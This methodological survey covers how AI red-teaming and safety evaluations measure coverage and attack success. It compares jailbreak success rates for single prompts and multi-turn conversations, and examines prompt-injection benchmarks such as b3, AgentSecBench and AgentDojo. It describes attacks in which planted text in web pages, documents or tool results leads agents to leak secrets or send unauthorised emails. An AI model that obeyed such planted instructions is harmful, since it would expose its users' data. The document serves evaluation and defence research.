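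Software engineers have long had the same worry about test suites that find no bugs. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide published by NIST, describes several measures of code coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests executed. Branch coverage is the share of its decision points where the tests took both branches.

Suppose an email program asks for confirmation if the recipient is outside the company, then sends the message. A single test with an outside recipient executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. But no test has checked what happens when the recipient is a colleague, so the decision point doesn't count towards branch coverage. Kuhn and colleagues regard full statement coverage as a sanity check at best. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires a much stricter measure for software whose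 failure could kill everyone aboard an aircraft. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Covering every path through a program is usually impossible. A sequence of n yes-or-no decisions has 2ⁿ paths, so 270 decisions produce more paths than there are atoms in the universe. Engineers therefore settle for weaker measures that they can compute.

Code coverage doesn't apply directly to a language model, because nobody wrote its behaviour as a set of branches. Some researchers instead count patterns in the model's internal activity, as *RACC* (2026) does. Others count the inputs and actions that a tester can see from outside, and they can use methods from combinatorial testing to do so.

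### Combinatorial testing

Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a router that fails only when it uses one protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. Testing each protocol at normal traffic would miss this, as would testing another protocol at high traffic. Pairwise testing includes every pair of values in at least one test. It needs few tests because each one covers many pairs. In one of their examples, an application must run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, and ten tests cover every pair.

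This works if failures rarely need many conditions at once. In a NASA database application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. In the applications Kuhn and colleagues discuss, no failure needed more than six. They still warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. These figures come from conventional software, including medical devices and a web browser, so they don't show how many conditions a failure in a language model system needs.

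A tester can also measure how many combinations of values a suite covers, even if the suite was built for another purpose. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei on a NIST page, describes 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests included every possible pair of values. The calculation uses only the list of test inputs, so a tester can do it without a judge and before running any tests.

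As an illustration, suppose a tester of the office assistant wants to vary three factors:

- conversation depth: 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 turns
- tool-path length: 1, 2, 3 or 4 calls
- context length: 8,000, 32,000, 100,000, 300,000 or 900,000 tokens

Five turn counts, four tool-call counts and five context lengths give 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 combinations. A tester who starts from one turn, one call and 8,000 tokens, and then changes one factor at a time, tests 1 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 12 of them. There are 20 + 25 + 20 = 65 pairs of values from different factors to cover.

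| Test set | Combinations tested | Pairs covered, of 65 | Triples covered, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 12 | 25 | 12 |
| A suitable set of 25 | 25 | 65 | 25 |
| Everything | 100 | 65 | 100 |

To build the set of 25 tests, the tester pairs each depth once with each context length and rotates the path lengths, so that every depth and every context length appears with all four path lengths. If the assistant fails only in 20-turn conversations with 900,000 tokens, the set of 12 tests can't reveal the failure, but one of the 25 tests combines those two values. If the failure also requires a path of exactly four calls, the 25 tests may miss it, since they cover only a quarter of the possible combinations of depth, context length and path length.

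One test per combination may be enough for conventional software, which usually gives the same result each time, but a language model's results often vary between runs. Detecting a failure that occurs in 1% of runs takes about 300 runs per combination, so the set of 25 takes 7,500 runs and all 100 combinations take 30,000.

The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. If the tester in the illustration treated depth and context length as one factor with 25 values, covering every pair would take all 100 tests. "Full pairwise coverage" could therefore mean either 25 tests or 100, and a reader might never see how the tester defined the factors.

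These 100 combinations specify how many calls the assistant makes, but not which tools it calls. The simulated environment in *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 914 tools, which allow 914³ = 763,551,944 ordered sequences of three calls, counting those that repeat a tool.

Combinatorial testing can also cover the order of events. Ten events can happen in 3,628,800 orders, but according to Kuhn and colleagues, 14 tests are enough to cover every relative order of any three of them. Their tester sets the order by plugging in one device before another, whereas in an agent test the model chooses the tool calls. The tester can only set a task that should lead to a certain sequence of calls, then read the trajectory to see whether it did.

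### What researchers count

Papers on language models use "coverage" and "diversity" for several different counts.

| Measure | What it counts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Tool coverage | Tools called at least once, as a share of those available | How the agent used the tool |
| Distinct tool paths | Different ordered sequences of calls | The details of each call, such as which file the agent read |
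| Overlap between paths | Tools that two paths share, as a share of all tools in either | The order of the calls |
| Policy categories | Categories of forbidden content in which testers found a failure | Categories that they tested without finding one |
| Harmful intents | Specific harms that the tests aim at, such as leaking a password | Different routes to the same harm |
| Numbers of turns | Conversation lengths that the suite includes | What happens in the conversation |

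Tool coverage, the fraction of an agent's tools that the tests call, is the simplest measure. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent with ten tools whose tests call only three, for a coverage of 0.30. A tool called once with a trivial input counts as much as one tested in many ways, so Bhardwaj adds a separate measure for extreme inputs, such as empty lists or very long strings.

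Distinct paths are easy to count but hard to turn into a share, because an agent with no limit on its calls has no fixed number of possible paths. Bhardwaj suggests estimating the total with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If the tests produced d distinct paths, of which f₁ appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, then

estimated total = d + f₁² / 2f₂

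With 30 distinct paths, 12 of them seen once and six seen twice, the estimated total is 30 + 144/12 = 42, and coverage is 30/42, or 71%. If the next run produces a new path, the estimated total rises to about 45 and coverage falls to 69%, although the tester has now seen more. The formula also extrapolates from the tests already run, so if all of those were innocent requests, it gives little information about the paths that an attacker could cause.

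For overlap, Jung and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of tools in two paths, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one path reads a file, looks up a contact and sends an email, while another reads a file, sends an email and creates a calendar entry. Together they use four different tools and share two of them, so their similarity is 0.5. A low average means the paths in a suite use different tools. But the measure ignores order, so reading the payroll file and then sending an email has a similarity of 1 with making the same two calls in reverse, which is safer. Jung and colleagues also caution that two paths with little overlap may fail for the same reason.

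Evaluators need to state the range of possible conversation lengths before they can calculate what share of it they tested. SafeDialBench has conversations of three to ten turns. If a product allows up to 20 turns, those conversations cover eight of 20 possible lengths, or 40%. Some researchers count combinations instead. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), for example, pairs each category of risk with each attack strategy.

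### SIRAJ

In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built a test generator designed to produce varied tests. They assembled 16 agents from 123 tools for email, banking, travel and other tasks, and assigned four categories of risk to each agent. For each of the 64 pairings, a language model listed six specific harms and then wrote five test cases per harm. The researchers gave the model the earlier cases for the same harm and told it to change either the tool path or the conditions in the environment.

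This produced 1,920 test cases. Zhou and colleagues compared them with 429 cases from Agent-SafetyBench, the fixed benchmark that the tools came from. They also tried two simpler generators, one that skipped the list of harms and one that had no access to its earlier cases.

| Test suite | Test cases | Distinct tool paths per pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 429 | 5.8 |
| Generator without a list of harms or earlier cases | 1,920 | 15.6 |
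| Generator with a list of harms only | 1,920 | 18.3 |
| SIRAJ | 1,920 | 28.4 |
| SIRAJ, random sample | 429 | 6.6 |

Most of the advantage over Agent-SafetyBench comes from having more tests, since it nearly disappears when the two test sets are the same size. But that equal-size comparison can't show much difference, because 429 cases leave only 6.7 for each pairing. The generators are easier to compare because they have 30 cases per pairing. Letting the model see its earlier cases raised the number of distinct paths from 18.3 to 28.4, close to the maximum.

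SIRAJ's generator also did well on harmful intents. The simplest generator's 30 cases contained 6.68 distinct harms on average. The number of distinct harms in SIRAJ's cases depends on how many the tester asks for, and it kept rising as Zhou and colleagues asked for more, up to 15.

The paths in the table are those a model expected the agent to take. Zhou and colleagues compared them with unsafe runs by an agent using GPT-5-mini and found that the agent had carried out 63.5% of the expected paths in full. Most of the others came close, but a tester who needs to know which paths the agent took should count them from the trajectories.

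In a second stage, another model rewrites test cases that the agent refused, to make them more persuasive. On average, 94% of the paths were still distinct after this rewriting, which could have made the tests alike again if the model had relied on one trick. Zhou and colleagues report ASR separately from the path count, which would be the same if every agent had refused every request. In that respect, the path count resembles code coverage.

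### Jailbreak-Zero

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) use "coverage" in a different sense in *Jailbreak-Zero*. They object to tests built on a fixed list of harmful requests, because developers can train a model to refuse those requests without making it safer in general. Their attacker receives only a policy, which describes a whole category of forbidden content, and writes thousands of single prompts that try to make the target violate it. They use the 14 policies of Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content. These policies cover categories such as violent crimes, privacy and elections.

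For tests in one language, with P policies,

coverage = (number of policies with ASR above 10%) / P

A successful prompt counts only if it differs enough from earlier successes, to stop the attacker from inflating the total with small rewordings. In the experiments, a prompt succeeded only if all five of the target's sampled replies were unsafe. A diversity score gives the number of topics found when up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy are grouped by meaning. A third score, fidelity, measures how closely the prompts resemble what real users type.

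| Attacker, against Llama 3.1 8B | Policies covered | Average ASR | Topics per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196.1 |
| Untrained, told to avoid earlier topics | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225.3 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 181.9 |
| Trained on successful prompts, with near-duplicates removed | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346.4 |

Training the attacker on attacks that had worked raised coverage and attack success rate but reduced the number of topics. Removing near-duplicates from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics but lowered coverage by one policy. A tester who reported only coverage would prefer the third attacker, trained with the near-duplicates, to the fourth, trained without them, though the fourth found failures on far more topics.

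Hu and colleagues say that higher coverage means either a more effective attack method or a less safe model. In the table, coverage rose from nine policies to 13 against the same target, so the increase reflects the method. They also compared models using the untrained attacker, which covered 11 policies on Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models but nine on Llama 3.1, and they conclude that Llama 3.1 is safer.

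This makes the measure different from code coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests reached, whether or not they found a bug. Damianakis and Psounis also count a technique as covered only if it succeeds at least once. On either measure, a model that resisted every attack would score zero, however thorough the testing. Hu and colleagues' attacker wrote prompts for all 14 policies, so its coverage of the policies, as software engineers use the term, was 100% from the start.

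## Do conversations expose failures that single prompts miss?

Some models do well in single-turn tests and badly in multi-turn tests, so a tester who runs only single prompts will miss failures. It is harder to tell whether the conversation itself causes these failures, because a multi-turn test usually also gives the attacker more tries, often uses different attack goals, and may require the judge to read more text. Any of these differences can raise the attack success rate (ASR), even if the model's access to earlier turns has no effect.

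### Paired tests of 15 closed models

In May 2026 Cisco published results from single-turn and multi-turn tests of 15 closed models (models that outsiders can use but not download) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt its messages to the model's earlier replies. Cisco ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model.

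In a blog post about the study, Cisco says that the findings should inform security products such as AI Defense, which it sells to companies that use AI. Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that AI Defense will also use a model from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Cisco gains if customers worry about multi-turn attacks, which is a good reason to check how it arrived at its numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong.

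Nine of the 15 models show the range of results:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
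| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models. Five of those did worse in conversations, and the other three, all from Amazon's Nova family, did better. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold in conversations. Someone choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite on single prompts would clearly have picked GPT-5.4, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models.

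Grok 4.1 Fast can answer directly or first work through the request in writing, which developers call reasoning. With reasoning on, its multi-turn rate fell by 44.83 points and its single-turn rate by about ten. This comparison is better controlled than the one between single prompts and conversations, because Cisco used the same tests and changed one setting. Because that setting affects the results so much, a rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" is hard to interpret unless the tester states whether reasoning was on.

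In the multi-turn test, success rates varied far more between models than between attack strategies. Average success for the five main strategies ranged from 20.04% to 29.89%, but for each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

In an earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) found a more uniform pattern. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, and all eight did worse in conversations. The average ASR rose from 13.11% for single prompts to 64.21% for conversations. They describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, although the rates in their table give ratios from 1.7 to 8.5.

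They also suggest that labs which emphasise safety produce models with smaller gaps, citing Google's Gemma 3 1B, which had the smallest gap. The 2026 results don't fit this well, since the largest increase was in another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemma 3 1B was also the smallest of the eight models, and its gap may have been small simply because it was bad at following a long conversation.

### Whether both tests pursued the same goals

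The difference between the two rates would measure the effect of conversation only if both tests used the same goals, and they probably didn't. In 2025, Chang and colleagues drew 1,024 single prompts at random from a private database, but built their conversations around 96 separately defined goals. In the 2026 study, Cisco sorts single prompts by content types such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, but sorts conversations by different categories, including murder, bomb threats and prompt extraction. Cisco describes no matching between the two sets and calls its approach "comparative rather than causal".

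A different mix of topics could move a model's average attack success rate by many points. Across the 15 models, multi-turn attacks about murder succeeded 61.33% of the time and those about bomb threats 3.70%, although these figures come from only 75 and 54 attacks. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so the single-turn rate also depends partly on how many of those they chose.

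The Nova results are the best evidence that the two tests differ in more than the number of turns. If both had the same goals and the same judge, and counted an attack as a success when any reply was harmful, an attacker with several turns could match the single-turn rate by opening with the best single prompt, and later turns could only add to it. Real attackers don't always attack this effectively, but a fall from 63.61% to 28.87% is still hard to explain unless the single prompts were stronger, their goals were easier or the judging differed. If such differences can hide the effect of conversation for Nova Lite, they may also explain part of the rise for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Pro.

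### How much retrying could explain

GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts. Suppose an attacker tried ten times for each goal, and each try had that chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.0274)¹⁰ = 24.3%

which is almost the same as GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate of 24.68%. The match is a coincidence, since ten independent tries was not Cisco's budget. But it shows that a ninefold rise doesn't require any weakness specific to conversation.

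Real prompts break the assumption of independence, because some almost always fail and others almost always work. *MultiBreak* offers a way to see how much this matters. It is a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations, each two to six turns long, with 2,665 distinct harmful goals. Its developers ran these conversations and four older datasets up to ten times against several models. Two of the results for the older datasets start close to 2.74%:

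| Dataset and target model | Success in one try | Success within ten tries | Expected if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe, against GPT-4.1-mini | 1.9% | 4.4% | 17.5% |
| RedQueen, against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.9% | 22.5% | 25.5% |

In the RedQueen case, retrying had almost as much effect as it would if the attempts were independent, but in the CoSafe case it had very little. We can't tell which case is closer to GPT-5.4 without knowing how its chance of failure varied from prompt to prompt.

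Resending a single prompt can also rival elaborate attacks. In an experiment for *Comparison requires valid measurement*, researchers at Microsoft sent each of 160 unaltered prompts 50 times, with no follow-up messages, to an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, set to produce unusually random output. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about 50 tries each, had reported 88% for the best method against the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 prompts asked for nothing very harmful.

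### The margin of error

Cisco's multi-turn rates are also less precise than they look. Its margins of error use a standard approximation,

margin = 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n )

where p is the observed rate and n the number of attacks. For GPT-5.4, with about 466 attacks, this gives 3.9 points on either side of 24.68%. But those attacks came from about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If only the conversations are independent, n is 97 and the margin is 8.6 points.

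The truth probably lies between these two figures. Statisticians handle such cases with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of attacks per conversation, here about 4.8, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A correlation of zero gives back all 466 attacks, and a correlation of one gives 97. At 0.5 the effective sample size is about 161 and the margin is 6.7 points.

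GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is far above its single-turn rate even with the widest margin of error. The ranking of the safer models is less certain. Eight models had multi-turn rates between 7.89% (Nova 2 Lite) and 16.20% (Claude Opus 4.6). The margin of error on that 8.3-point difference is 4.1 points if all attacks are independent, but 9.1 points if only the conversations are independent. In the second case, even the best and worst of the eight might not really differ. Comparing models goal by goal could be more precise, if both models faced the same goals.

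### What budgets and judges do to the rate

*MT-JailBench* measures the effect of budget and judge directly. Its developers ran five published multi-turn attacks against 159 of HarmBench's behaviours. Each attack ran with settings from its original paper and up to 50 interactions with the target, and again with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also counted successes in two ways, first with the attack's own judge and then only where three judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

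| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges agree | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

CoA looked like the best attack under the original conditions and Crescendo the worst, but Crescendo did better than CoA when the budget was smaller and all three judges had to agree. FITD lost only about six points from the smaller budget but 59 from requiring the judges to agree, whereas the smaller budget accounted for more of ActorBreaker's drop. XTeaming finished first, although its lead over Crescendo could be due to chance with only 159 behaviours.

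Requiring three judges to agree doesn't give the true rate either. It removes many false alarms, but it also discards every real failure that at least one judge missed. *MT-JailBench* has no single-turn condition, so it can't show whether conversation helps an attacker. It does show that multi-turn rates for a single model can range from 7.6% to 81.1% depending on the attack, the budget and the judge, a much wider spread than Cisco's 22-point gap for the newer GPT-5.4.

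Unequal numbers of attempts also distort comparisons outside multi-turn testing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* discusses a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper's method counted as successful if any of 392 replies per prompt succeeded, while the rival had one reply. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

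Evaluations can avoid this problem by reporting the attacker's budget as the result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In tests of four models under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

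Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different mistakes on different material. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the example of two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge might catch 90% of one system's failures and flag 30% of its safe answers, giving a measured ASR of 60%, but catch 76% of the other's failures and flag 16% of its safe answers, giving 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. The same could happen when comparing single replies with long conversations, so a tester needs to check the judge separately on each.

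*MultiBreak* shows how large these differences can be. For its conversations with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the ASR was 83.3% with Llama Guard as the judge and 26.6% with a judge from OpenAI. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 74.8% and 80.4%. In a sample of answers that people also read, the OpenAI judge's verdicts matched theirs on 91% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers but only 13% of the DeepSeek model's. The RedQueen figures given earlier are therefore doubtful, because they came from the same OpenAI judge.

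### Whether success rises with the number of turns

*MultiBreak* also found that, for the same goals, attacks succeeded more often in conversations than in single prompts, and that the advantage grew with the number of turns. In one category, the attack success rate (ASR) was 44.8 points higher for six-turn conversations than for single prompts.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the single prompts came from a different attack generator. The developers also kept a conversation only if it succeeded in at least 75% of its trials across several smaller models and judges, and they don't describe a similar filter for the single prompts. The 44.8-point figure comes from the five categories where single prompts did worst. Some of those low scores were probably due to chance, so a second measurement would tend to show improvement even if using multiple turns made no difference.

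A smaller comparison used 50 new goals from another dataset:

| Target model | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations succeeded more often than single prompts against all three models, but longer conversations had no consistent advantage over shorter ones. The samples were small, so a rate of 8% on 50 prompts is only four successes, with a Wilson interval of about 3% to 19%. The attackers differed here too, since the single prompts came unchanged from the dataset and a model trained to write attacks produced the conversations.

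### The same content in one message or several

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which the content of each of 382 test cases was sent both as a single message and over several turns. Single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and conversations 24.1%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

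However, the two formats often succeeded on different cases. With Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns, so single-turn testing would have missed them, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single message, and some worked only as a single message. These figures are rough because the 382 cases were spread over eight models, so each model's results probably rest on a dozen or two successes.

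Gibbs and colleagues came closer than Cisco or MultiBreak to changing only the format. But their conversations followed a script, so the experiment doesn't measure what an attacker gains by adapting to the model's replies. The models they tested are also several generations old.

*M2S* reports that multi-turn attacks written by people remain effective when condensed into single prompts. This fits the small average difference that Gibbs and colleagues found. It also suggests that conversation may help more with finding an attack than with carrying it out. If so, a developer could store successful attacks as single prompts and rerun them easily, but would still need conversations to find new ones.

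### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of conversation, a tester would have to keep the model, its settings, the goals, the attacker, the number of messages and the judge the same, and change only whether the model sees the earlier turns. This is easy to arrange, because the developer's software sends the history with each request and can leave it out. The experiment needs three conditions:

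| Condition | Messages per goal | Attacker sees earlier replies | Model sees earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Separate tries | 10 | Yes | No |
| Conversation | 10 | Yes | Yes |

If separate tries succeed more often than a single prompt, the attacker gains from retrying and adapting. If a conversation succeeds more often than separate tries, the history itself helps the attacker. Cisco's comparison has no comparable condition to separate tries, so it can't distinguish these effects. Chang and colleagues propose that future work send the same single prompts three and five times, which would help separate them but wouldn't test adaptation.

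The judge should read all ten replies together in both ten-message conditions, since harm can build up over several replies. Each goal should count once, however many of its replies are harmful, and the margin of error should be calculated from the number of goals. An attacker trained to steer conversations would be at a disadvantage in separate tries, so using it in both conditions could exaggerate the effect of history. A careful tester would repeat the experiment with an attacker trained for separate tries.

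The experiment would also need more goals than many existing tests have. Suppose separate tries succeed on 20% of goals and conversations on 30%. If each condition uses different goals, a tester needs about 290 goals per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If conversations succeed on only 25%, the tester needs about 1,100 per condition. Using the same goals in both conditions would usually reduce these numbers. The size of the reduction depends on how often the two conditions succeed on the same goals.

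## Can tool use be judged one call at a time?

An employee asks an assistant to email this week's report to the client contact listed in a shared document. The assistant reads the document, looks up the contact, lists the files on a shared drive, exports the report and sends the email. It has permission for all five calls, but an internal report has now left the company. Jung and colleagues open their paper on X-AgentRed with this hypothetical example and attribute the leak to a manipulated link between services. For instance, someone might have changed the contact in the shared document.

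The email call looks harmless by itself, but a judge who saw the recipient and the attachment and knew the report was internal would spot the mistake. The history would show where the address came from. Because the model receives that history with every request, a tester can recreate its input at the fifth call and test that decision without running the first four. But the tester has to know beforehand which call to test.

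### The b3 benchmark

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduces b3, a benchmark built from recreated moments of this kind, which it calls threat snapshots. Each snapshot contains everything the model would receive at one step, a place to insert the attack, and a function that scores the model's output from 0 to 1. Most of the researchers work for Lakera, which sells AI security products, and two are at the UK AI Security Institute.

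Each of the ten snapshots represents a different application. In four, the attacker is the user, who might try to make an office messaging assistant send an unauthorised email. In the other six, the attack arrives through material such as a web page, a tool's description or a stored memory. For example, a travel planner reads a malicious website and may put a phishing link in the itinerary. Each application has three versions: one with minimal security instructions, one with fuller instructions, and one that adds the same model to judge the output.

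Bazinska and colleagues collected attacks through a game in which 947 people tried to break the applications, each playing against one of seven models. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75 out of 100. The researchers reran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the seven best for each version of each application, or 210 in total. These averaged 0.56 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.18 for the attacks in the public dataset, which leaves out the strongest ones.

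To score a model, they run each application's 21 attacks against all three versions, five times each, which gives 3,150 outputs. The vulnerability score is the average,

V = (1/30) Σ_versions (1/21) Σ_attacks (1/5) Σ_repeats s

where s is the score of one output and a lower V is better. V is not quite an attack success rate (ASR), because an output that reveals part of a secret can earn part of the score.

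Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the 34 models. Turning on reasoning helped most models, though not the smallest ones, and model size made little difference. A model's resistance varied with the kind of task, so the best choice for a chatbot might not be the best for an agent that sends email. Newer models may have an advantage in this comparison, since the researchers chose attacks that worked well against seven models available in 2025.

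Bazinska and colleagues chose to test single decisions partly because simulating a whole agent takes a lot of work, which limits how many kinds of threat a benchmark can cover. Testing one decision also separates the model's weaknesses from ordinary faults in the software around it. Lakera adds in its account of b3 that full simulations are too complex to reproduce or scale.

They also argue that a model that is weak in a single step will be weak over several. That is plausible, but a model that passes single steps may still be unsafe over several. A low b3 score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is weak.

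For longer attacks, they suggest a chain of snapshots. In their example, a research agent reads a malicious web page and passes a report to a trading agent, which places an order for shares. One snapshot tests whether the attack gets into the report, and another tests whether the report triggers the order. They would use the lower of the two scores as a lower bound on the risk. But if each step works half the time, the lower score is 50% while the whole chain works only 25% of the time. Other routes to the same harm may add to the risk, so the true figure could be above or below the one they propose.

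### AgentSecBench

AgentSecBench, the framework by Alpay and Alpay, also scores one output at a time. It has three tests, called games. In the instruction game, a document contains an instruction to print a marker instead of just summarising. In the retrieval game, the model's input includes another client's record, which contains a secret. In the capability game, a tool result contains a request for an action that the user's policy forbids.

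The experiments used eight cases of each game, two very small models (Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B) and six defence settings. Each case also had a harmless version, bringing the total to 576 runs. The models never produced a marker or forbidden action in the harmless runs, so the violations below are all responses to attacks.

| Defence | Instruction game, of 16 | Retrieval game, of 16 | Capability game, of 16 |
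|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Labels around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing other clients' secrets | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removing forbidden actions from tool results | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing other clients' secrets stopped every leak but did nothing to stop forbidden actions. With this defence, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 33% across the three games, but that average is not representative of any single game. A developer who tested only what passes from the file store to the model would not have learned whether tool results could lead to forbidden actions.

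Zero violations in 16 cases is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 19%. The benchmark also ran no tools. It counted a forbidden action whenever the model's text named one, so its results can't show whether the surrounding software would have carried out the action.

### Harm that comes several calls later

Hofer, Fischer and Baader, in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, object that b3 grades only the next tool call. A malicious call may come three steps later, the agent may reach the same result with a different tool, or it may do damage as a side effect of something else. All three work for Snyk, another company that sells security products, so both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. They raise the objection in a side note while presenting Snyk's own test, and they give no figures for how many failures b3 misses.

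The objection is only partly fair to b3, since four of its ten applications have no tools and are graded on their text, but the basic problem is real. Suppose the office assistant reads a poisoned document and its next call looks up a contact. A test of that call alone would record a pass, even if the assistant went on to email the payroll file to that contact. A tester could add another snapshot just before the email, but would have to invent the calls leading up to it. The model might never have made those calls, or might have done the same harm with different ones.

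### Running the whole task

Evaluators can instead let the agent finish its task in an executed environment, where software carries out each tool call and returns a result. The tools may be real programs, working copies with invented data, or a language model that makes up plausible results. An injection test must then check both whether the agent did the user's task and whether it obeyed the attacker's planted instruction.

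In Snyk's version, the environment might contain a bill with a placeholder where an attacker could write. When the agent opens the bill, an attacker model fills in the placeholder and the agent continues. If the attack fails, the software rewinds the agent and the environment to the same point and tries another attack, until one works or the budget runs out. Where possible, the final check is based on what happened, such as whether a secret reached the attacker's server, regardless of which tool the agent used or how it encoded the secret.

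A test that actually runs the tools can still be unrealistic. Snyk's test of a human-resources assistant uses a salary tool that deliberately has no access check, so only the model's refusal protects other employees' records. This is a sensible way to test the model, but many real systems would block the request even if the model didn't refuse it.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, made this design popular. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), the benchmark covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and pairs each user task with an attacker's task. It determines success from the final state of the environment and the record of tool calls.

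AgentDojo's original attacks now succeed much less often against some models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports an attack success rate below 10% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no defence. Adding PI-Guard as a defence reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then completed only 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%. The attacks generated by AutoDojo still succeeded 8.2% of the time against the defended agent. In *IterInject* (2026), attacks that adapted to feedback did better than AgentDojo's fixed attacks against all four models tested, reaching a 47.8% success rate against a DeepSeek model.

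An attack's success also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, AutoDojo's attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open, 23.2% in intermediate cases, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. A tester who looks only at the call after the poisoned text could easily miss this, because the cause is in the user's first message.

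A score of zero can also mean that the agent did very little. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero on AgentDojo in *Render Before Reading* (2026), but it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act. They also compared a strict count of successes, which requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the correct details, with a relaxed count, which includes attempts with wrong or missing details. An attempted payment to a mistyped account does no damage, but it shows that the agent obeyed the attacker.

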